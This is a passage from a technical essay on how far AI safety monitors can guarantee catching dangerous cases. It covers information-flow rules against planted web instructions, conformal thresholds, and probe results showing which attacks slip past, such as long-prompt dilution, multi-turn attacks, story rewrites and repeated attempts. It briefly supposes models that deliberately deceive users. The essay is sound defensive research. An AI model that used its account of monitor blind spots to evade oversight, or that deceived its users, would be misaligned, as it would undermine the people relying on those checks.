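| Kernels | Library versions, batch size, combined operations, and either the order of addition or a bound for every order | A software update changes how the system adds |
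| Hardware | The processor model, driver and arithmetic settings | The same program rounds differently on a new processor |
| Proof | The specification, the input domain, the certificate and the checker's version | A verifier bug or a changed limit goes unnoticed |
| Monitor's code | The exact program, its limits, where it reads activations, and its response to NaN or a missing reading | The monitor reads a different copy of the values or accepts an invalid one |

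## Choosing what to give up and bounding the misses that remain

Few deployed monitors will meet every condition on that checklist. An engineer who cannot meet them all can still keep part of the guarantee and has some choice about which part to give up.

| What the engineer gives up | What the guarantee still covers | Where this fits |
|---|---|---|
| A few listed exceptions | Every case that avoids them | The exceptions are rare and well understood |
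| All inputs outside a narrow domain | Every input inside it | The system does one task with predictable inputs |
| Dangers that involve no action | Every forbidden action | An agent works through software tools |
| Any limit on misses | Every alarm is real | Alarms have serious consequences and misses do little harm |
| Zero misses | All but a stated share of dangerous cases | Dangerous examples are plentiful and nobody is trying to evade the monitor |

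### Listing exceptions and narrowing the domain

Designers of program analysers often deliberately leave out a few features of a programming language. JavaScript's eval, for example, runs text as code. The text may not exist until the program runs, so a sound analyser has to assume it could do anything, which makes the results too imprecise to use. Many analysers instead assume that eval does nothing unless they can work out the text in advance.

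*In Defense of Soundiness* (Livshits, Sridharan and colleagues, 2015) defines a "soundy" analyser as one that treats most of the language soundly but makes specific exceptions that experts know about. Livshits and colleagues accept such exceptions because many uses of the tools can tolerate misses, but they object to papers that mention them only in passing. For example, "sound except for eval" is a weak claim because very few large JavaScript programs avoid eval. They therefore ask researchers to name each exception and measure how much it matters on their test programs.

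A monitor's designer can sometimes make the monitor raise an alarm on an exception instead of only listing it. If the proof covers prompts of up to 1,000 tokens, a program can count the tokens and raise an alarm on anything longer. The check is then sound for prompts of every length, but it raises more false alarms. This works only if a program can recognise the exception. The proofs about generated camera images, for instance, cover only images that the generator can produce, and it is hard to tell whether a real photograph is one of them.

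Narrowing the domain worked for Astrée because flight programs resemble one another. Bensalem and colleagues point out that developers use learned components largely for open and changing environments, such as city traffic. Narrowing the domain in those environments excludes many of the situations the system is meant to handle.

### Checking actions instead of activations

An exact monitor for an agent's actions is possible whenever each forbidden action can be recognised as it occurs, so engineers can often get a stronger guarantee by ignoring the activations and controlling the tools. Suppose an assistant can read web pages and make payments, and a page contains hidden text telling it to send money to a stranger. A classifier would have to recognise that instruction in any wording. Under an information-flow rule, the software labels everything from the web as untrusted, gives the same label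 to whatever the model produces after reading it, and blocks any payment that carries the label. The wording of the hidden text makes no difference because the check only compares labels.

The rule also blocks harmless payments. If the user asks the assistant to read a shop's page and buy the cheapest kettle, the rule blocks the purchase because it depends on untrusted text. Some systems reduce such false alarms by storing untrusted text in a variable, which the model can pass to a tool without reading. An assistant that forwards a web page this way can still make a payment afterwards, because the page has not influenced its decisions.

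According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), several systems from 2025 enforce such rules without showing them to the model, so the model runs into blocks it could have avoided. The paper's planner, PRUDENTIA, is given the rules and tracks its current label. It can plan around a restriction, ask the user to endorse data as trustworthy, or ask for approval of a single tool call. Once it opens one variable without an endorsement, everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted, and keeping the other variables closed no longer helps. Endorsements and approvals make the agent more useful, but the guarantee does not hold if the user approves the wrong thing.

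Untrusted data can also cause harm if the agent saves it during one request and uses it in a later one. *SPA* (2026) addresses this by fixing a complete plan before any tool runs and attaching labels to saved results, so the restrictions still apply to later requests. Its tests show that strong enforcement makes the agent less useful.

*AgentVisor* (2026) combines labels with least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. It reports a violation to the agent, which can then correct its plan, instead of ending the run. This makes a false alarm less disruptive. However, judging whether an action suits the user's request depends on meaning, so it is harder to guarantee than a comparison of labels.

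Controlling a model's tool use does not prevent harm done by words alone, such as when a chatbot explains how to make a poison.

### Proving that the alarms are real

An engineer can also reverse the guarantee, so that the check never raises a false alarm but may miss a dangerous case. Suppose an analysis shows that an output lies between l and u, and outputs above a limit T are dangerous. A sound check accepts only if u ≤ T, while the reversed check raises an alarm only if l > T. When l ≤ T < u, the sound check rejects a case that may be safe, and the reversed check accepts a case that may be dangerous.

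Facebook's RacerD is a tool that looks for data races and leans towards avoiding false alarms. In a data race, two parts of a program use the same memory at the same time, at least one of them writes to it, and no shared lock makes them take turns. By 2018, Facebook's developers had fixed more than 2,500 races that RacerD found. To explain why so few of its reports were false, Gorogiannis, O'Hearn and Sergey (2018) proved in *A True Positives Theorem for a Static Race Detector* that an idealised version of RacerD reports only real races, provided that the program has no recursion and can take either branch of every condition.

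The second assumption is false for most programs. A condition may rule out the run that contains the race, which makes the report a false alarm despite the theorem. Facebook's Android engineers told the team that the vast majority of their code uses simple locking that seldom depends on such conditions, so the assumption causes few false alarms there.

The version with the theorem made between 10% and 57% fewer reports than the tool in use, and some of the lost reports may have been real races. Two attempts to make RacerD miss fewer races produced too many false alarms for the company to adopt them. Gorogiannis and colleagues acknowledge that it is easy to write a race that the tool misses.

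This type of guarantee would suit a monitor whose alarms lead to closing someone's account, but not a filter against weapons, because the guarantee doesn't limit what the filter lets through.

### How many dangerous cases a bound needs

If some misses are acceptable, the engineer can try to bound how often they happen. Let q be the miss rate, the probability that the monitor accepts a randomly chosen dangerous case. The probability that it catches all of n independent dangerous cases is

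(1 − q)ⁿ.

A monitor with a 1% miss rate would catch 300 out of 300 dangerous cases only about 4.9% of the time. If a monitor catches all 300, its miss rate is therefore below about 1% with 95% confidence. Bounding the miss rate at q with this confidence takes about 3/q dangerous cases with no misses, so a bound of one in a million takes about three million cases.

At ten dangerous runs a day, the rate in the earlier example, collecting 300 cases from ordinary use would take a month, and collecting three million would take more than 800 years. Any miss increases the number of cases needed. Supporting a 1% bound requires 299 cases if the monitor misses none, but 473 if it misses one.

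Developers can write the dangerous cases themselves, but the formula assumes that the cases are independent. 300 rewordings of ten requests contain much less information than 300 separate requests. The cases must also be new to the monitor. If an engineer adjusts the monitor until it catches all 300, the result no longer bounds its miss rate.

### Setting a threshold from dangerous examples

Developers often fix a monitor's alarm threshold at a round number such as 0.5, but the same threshold can give different miss rates in different detectors. In *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (Sandireddy, 2026), one camera-based detector missed 17.3% of images with fire or smoke at a threshold of 0.5, and another missed 8.4%.

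Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods, instead sets the threshold from examples that the developer did not use for training. Only dangerous examples are necessary. Sort the scores of n dangerous examples from lowest to highest, choose a target miss rate α, and place the threshold at the score in position

k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. With 99 examples and a target of 5%, k is 5, so the monitor raises an alarm at or above the fifth-lowest score.

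If a new dangerous case comes from the same source as the 99 examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined order. The monitor misses the new case only if it scores below the fifth-lowest example, which would put it in one of the lowest five positions. The probability of a miss is therefore at most 5/100. This bound holds for any probe, but a bad probe meets it only by raising many false alarms.

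Sandireddy tested this on 4,306 images, setting the threshold on one half and measuring the result on the other, over 200 random splits. The average miss rate met targets of 10%, 5% and 1% for both detectors. With a 5% target, the false alarm rate was between 1.2% and 3.0%, depending on the detector and on how it combined several detections in one image. With a 1% target, it was between 6.7% and 21.9%. Some images with fire or smoke received a score of zero because the detector found nothing in them. A threshold low enough to catch those images would raise an alarm on every image.

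The 5% guarantee is an average over many possible sets of examples, and a developer has only one set. With 99 examples, the true miss rate is above 5% for about 44% of sets, and above 9% for about one set in 20. Neyman-Pearson methods set a stricter threshold, so that the true miss rate stays within the target with high probability. For 95% confidence with the same 99 examples, the threshold must be the second-lowest score instead of the fifth-lowest.

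The table gives the smallest number of dangerous examples with which each method can set a useful threshold.

| Target miss rate | Conformal, on average | Neyman-Pearson, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| One in a million | 999,999 | about 3 million |

With fewer examples than this, k is zero and the monitor has to raise an alarm on every case, so it at least misses no dangerous ones. When a conformal method limits false alarms instead, a monitor with too few examples never raises an alarm. *ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for language-model agents that plan maintenance, had 50 engines for calibration. A 1% limit on unnecessary interventions requires 99 engines, so the monitor never intervened at that setting.

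Many published monitors control false alarms in this way and set no limit on the miss rate. *ConformalGuard* (2026) gives the practical reason. If a filter is meant to send analysts 1% of legitimate emails, or 500 a day, a true rate of 1.5% sends them 750. Designers can set limits on both errors, but there may be no threshold that meets both. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), which is about models that control robots, tests each threshold against two targets at once and gives no verdicts if none passes.

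### When future cases differ from the examples

All these bounds assume that future dangerous cases resemble the calibration examples, as if both were random samples from the same collection. Formally, the conformal guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that every order of the old and new cases is equally likely.

A change of topic can break it. Suppose 90% of the examples concern explosives, where the monitor misses 1%, and 10% concern poisons, where it misses 40%. The overall miss rate is 4.9%, which meets a 5% target. If all of next month's dangerous requests concern poisons, the monitor will miss 40% of them. Sandireddy found a milder case. At the 5% target, the detectors missed between 8% and 9% of the images that contained smoke but no flames, which lower miss rates on easier images offset in the overall rate. Smoke is often the first sign of a fire, so the smoke-only images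 may matter most.

Bensalem and colleagues argue that existing methods cannot prove learned components safe, and they recommend statistical guarantees instead. These guarantees depend on how the system will be used, which they describe with an operational profile that assigns a probability to every possible input. The failure rate is the total probability of the inputs on which the system fails, so it depends on the profile as well as the system.

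An attacker deliberately breaks the assumption behind a statistical bound. If each new attempt has a 1% chance of getting past a monitor, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker can then repeat the successful prompt and share it with others, and the monitor may end up missing most dangerous requests. A sound check does not have this weakness, because its guarantee covers the worst case in its domain. Statistical bounds therefore suit accidents and honest mistakes far better than attacks.

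Developers can recalibrate with recent cases, which helps against slow changes in topic. But they first have to find the dangerous cases the monitor missed, because a set made only of cases it caught would make the miss rate look too low.

### A controlled miss rate for language models

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies these methods to a language model's output as the model produces it. A second model, the verifier, scores the output for safety after each step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. The monitor misses an unsafe output if no score falls below the threshold.

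To limit misses, they take n unsafe outputs and choose the lowest threshold for which

(m + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε,

where m is the number of those outputs that the monitor misses and ε is the target. With 99 outputs and a target of 5%, m can be at most 4. This is the same rule as alarming at the fifth-lowest score in the earlier example. A second version of the method replaces the left-hand side with an upper confidence bound, so that the guarantee holds with high probability instead of on average.

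Miss control was tested on mathematics problems, where an output counted as unsafe if its final answer was wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B, a much weaker model, solved 26%. The monitor kept the miss rate within the target for both, but a low target led to a high false alarm rate, especially for Claude. This is a particular problem for Claude because it has more correct answers to interrupt. If the false alarm rate were 20%, for example, the monitor would stop 18 correct answers in every 100 outputs from Claude to catch at most ten wrong ones.

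A better verifier would raise fewer false alarms. Mistral's own probabilities for the words it writes can replace the verifier without extra work, but they are much less effective. At a false alarm rate of about 30%, the monitor caught around half of the wrong answers with these probabilities and more than 90% with the verifier.

Schirmer and colleagues also studied harmful content but limited only the false alarms. With a verifier trained for that dataset, the monitor caught nearly all the harmful outputs. With Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, it caught fewer than 80% of the conversations in which human testers had succeeded in getting harmful answers. It is therefore still unknown how many more false alarms would result from holding misses on harmful content to 1% or 5%, and the number depends heavily on the verifier.

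### From a good ranking to a usable alarm

Researchers usually judge a probe by how well it ranks cases, measured as the probability that a random dangerous case scores higher than a random safe one. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tests how probes perform when they must raise alarms at a fixed threshold. Gao used safe cases to set thresholds that would, with 95% confidence, raise an alarm on at most 5% or 10% of new safe cases. The table shows monitors that combine activations with information from the text.

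| What the monitor predicts | Ranking | Caught at the 5% limit | Caught at the 10% limit | Actual false alarms at the 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A request with high stakes | 96% | 64% | 74% | 2% |
| The model will refuse | 93% | 72% | 78% | 9% |
| An agent will obey instructions planted by an attacker | 80% | 3% | 58% | 20% |
| A web-browsing agent will fail its task | 87% | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold |

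The monitor missed more than a third of the high-stakes requests at the 5% limit, despite a ranking score of 96%. That score averages over every possible threshold, but the performance of a usable alarm depends on the few safe cases with the highest scores.

The results on planted instructions are worse. One probe, which averaged the activations over the whole request, had a ranking score of 92% across individual attempts, but at the 5% limit it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal, and the main probe caught only two. At the 10% limit, the main probe raised false alarms on 14 of 75 cases, or 19%. If the test and calibration cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of a result at least that bad would have been about 0.2%, so the two sets probably differed, even though both came from the same benchmark.

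For the web-browsing agent, Gao had only 23 independent safe cases, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% limit and the 59 needed for 5%. He set no threshold and did not count the absence of false alarms as a success.

The numbers for planted instructions are small. Each case also groups ten attempts at one task, which makes both hits and false alarms more likely than in a single attempt. Activations helped in the first two tasks. For high-stakes requests at the 5% limit, a text-only monitor caught 38%, compared with 64% for the combined monitor. But these monitors missed many cases even though their thresholds allowed some false alarms. Holding misses to 1% would require much lower thresholds, which would raise the false alarm rates correspondingly.

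### What production probes achieve

Google has deployed probes on Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them. The table compares the paper's chosen probe with a linear probe that averages its score over the whole prompt, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that reads the prompt and classifies it.

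| | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Simple linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| Ordinary very long prompts | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Harmless questions about security | 6.7% | 14.1% | 11.4% |
| **Misses** | | | |
| Short attack requests | 8.6% | 8.6% | 13.7% |
| Attack requests inside very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% | 99.1% |
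| Attacks that develop over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% | 63.3% |
| Publicly known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% | 70.5% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 42.5% | 20.7% | 47.6% |

The simple probe missed 99.1% of the attacks in very long prompts because its average dilutes a short harmful request among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. The chosen probe takes the highest average over any ten-token window, so one suspicious passage is enough to flag the prompt. It handles long prompts well, although its training data contained only short ones. Neither the probe nor Flash does well against attacks written as stories, and a threshold calibrated on short requests would give a badly wrong bound on the miss rate for those attacks.

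Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds for a service in which attacks are rare, so they weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses. This is nearly the opposite of what a sound check requires. Their probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model. In their best combination, the probe decides the clear cases and passes the rest, about 8% of prompts, to Flash. The combination had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error are wide.

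Cyberattack requests are common enough to supply training data, but developers may have only a handful of examples of rarer dangers, such as a model that deliberately deceives its users. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, simulated this shortage with spam and dishonest answers. They trained probes on one to ten positive examples and either an equal number of negative examples or many more, up to 1,750 for spam. For the best probes, using many negative examples raised the share of spam caught at a 1% false alarm rate by about nine percentage points, and the share of dishonest answers caught by about three.

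They also had a language model write extra spam examples. Doubling the set this way helped about as much as doubling the real examples, but multiplying it by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, apparently because they learned the style of the generated text. The researchers caution that spam is a simple concept for a language model, so the results may not apply to subtle misbehaviour.

A handful of examples may be enough to train a useful probe, but too few to support a strong bound on misses. If the probe caught all of ten further dangerous examples, its miss rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. The developer would also have to keep those ten out of the training set, where they would have helped train the probe.

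### Probes that mostly repeat the model's own decision

A monitor is most useful when it catches harmful requests that the model would answer. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested whether probes do this. They built 38 readers (probes and similar methods that turn activations into a harm score) and applied them to 15 language models. The test prompts included harmful requests that had been reworded, framed persuasively or wrapped in jailbreaks, as well as harmless requests made to look suspicious.

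The researchers counted each refusal by a model as an alarm. A typical model refused 32% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones. The researchers then set each reader's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model had refused.

The result depended on which position's activations the method read. Latent Guard, a published method, caught 23% of the harmful prompts when it read the end of the user's request, fewer than the model's own refusals caught. It caught 44% when it read the last position before the reply. These figures are medians over the 15 models, and reading the last position clearly caught more than the refusals did in 12 of them.

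At that last position, however, the activations already contain the model's decision about whether to refuse. To separate this decision from a judgment of harm, Mishra and colleagues looked at prompts that one model refused and another answered. A score that measured only the harm in a prompt would rank these prompts the same way for both models. The scores from the last position instead followed each model's choice. Of the 38 readers, only those that closely followed the model's decision caught clearly more than the refusals did.

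A monitor of this kind can detect that a model came close to refusing, which a yes-or-no refusal does not show. But if a clever framing makes the model fully willing to help, the monitor's score falls too, and it fails along with the refusal it was supposed to back up. The better reading flagged 94% of the harmful prompts that the models had refused and only 18% of those they had answered.

Even the 18% overstates the benefit. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. In a check of 135 replies they had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help, and most of the others were partial answers or refusals in different words. Part of the improvement from 32% to 44% therefore comes from refusals the list missed.

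Readers at the end of the user's request were mostly independent of the model's decision, but they performed poorly on the altered prompts. A linear probe with 2,000 training examples of each kind caught about 31%, while a classifier that used only a numerical summary of the text caught 33%. On new prompts of the same kinds as the training examples, the readers had ranked harmful requests above harmless ones almost perfectly. A developer who calibrated a threshold on those prompts would have obtained an excellent bound on misses, but it would not have held for the altered prompts.

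### What developers claim for their monitors

Google and Anthropic claim to have measured the performance of the monitors discussed here, not to have proved it. Kramár and colleagues report error rates on separate test sets and write that they are "a long way from adversarial robustness". They add that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Anthropic's paper on its weapons filter reports refusal rates and the results of testers' attacks. Such tests are good evidence that the filter is hard to beat, but they do not bound the miss rate for future attacks, because testers choose their attempts deliberately and learn from earlier ones.

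Even a statistical guarantee would go beyond current practice. Schirmer and colleagues knew of no tool for monitoring language models that guarantees a limit on missed detections. Developers could start by publishing how many independent dangerous cases each reported miss rate is based on, how they collected those cases, and the results for each type of attack. An outsider could then calculate a bound on the miss rate and judge which future cases it covers.
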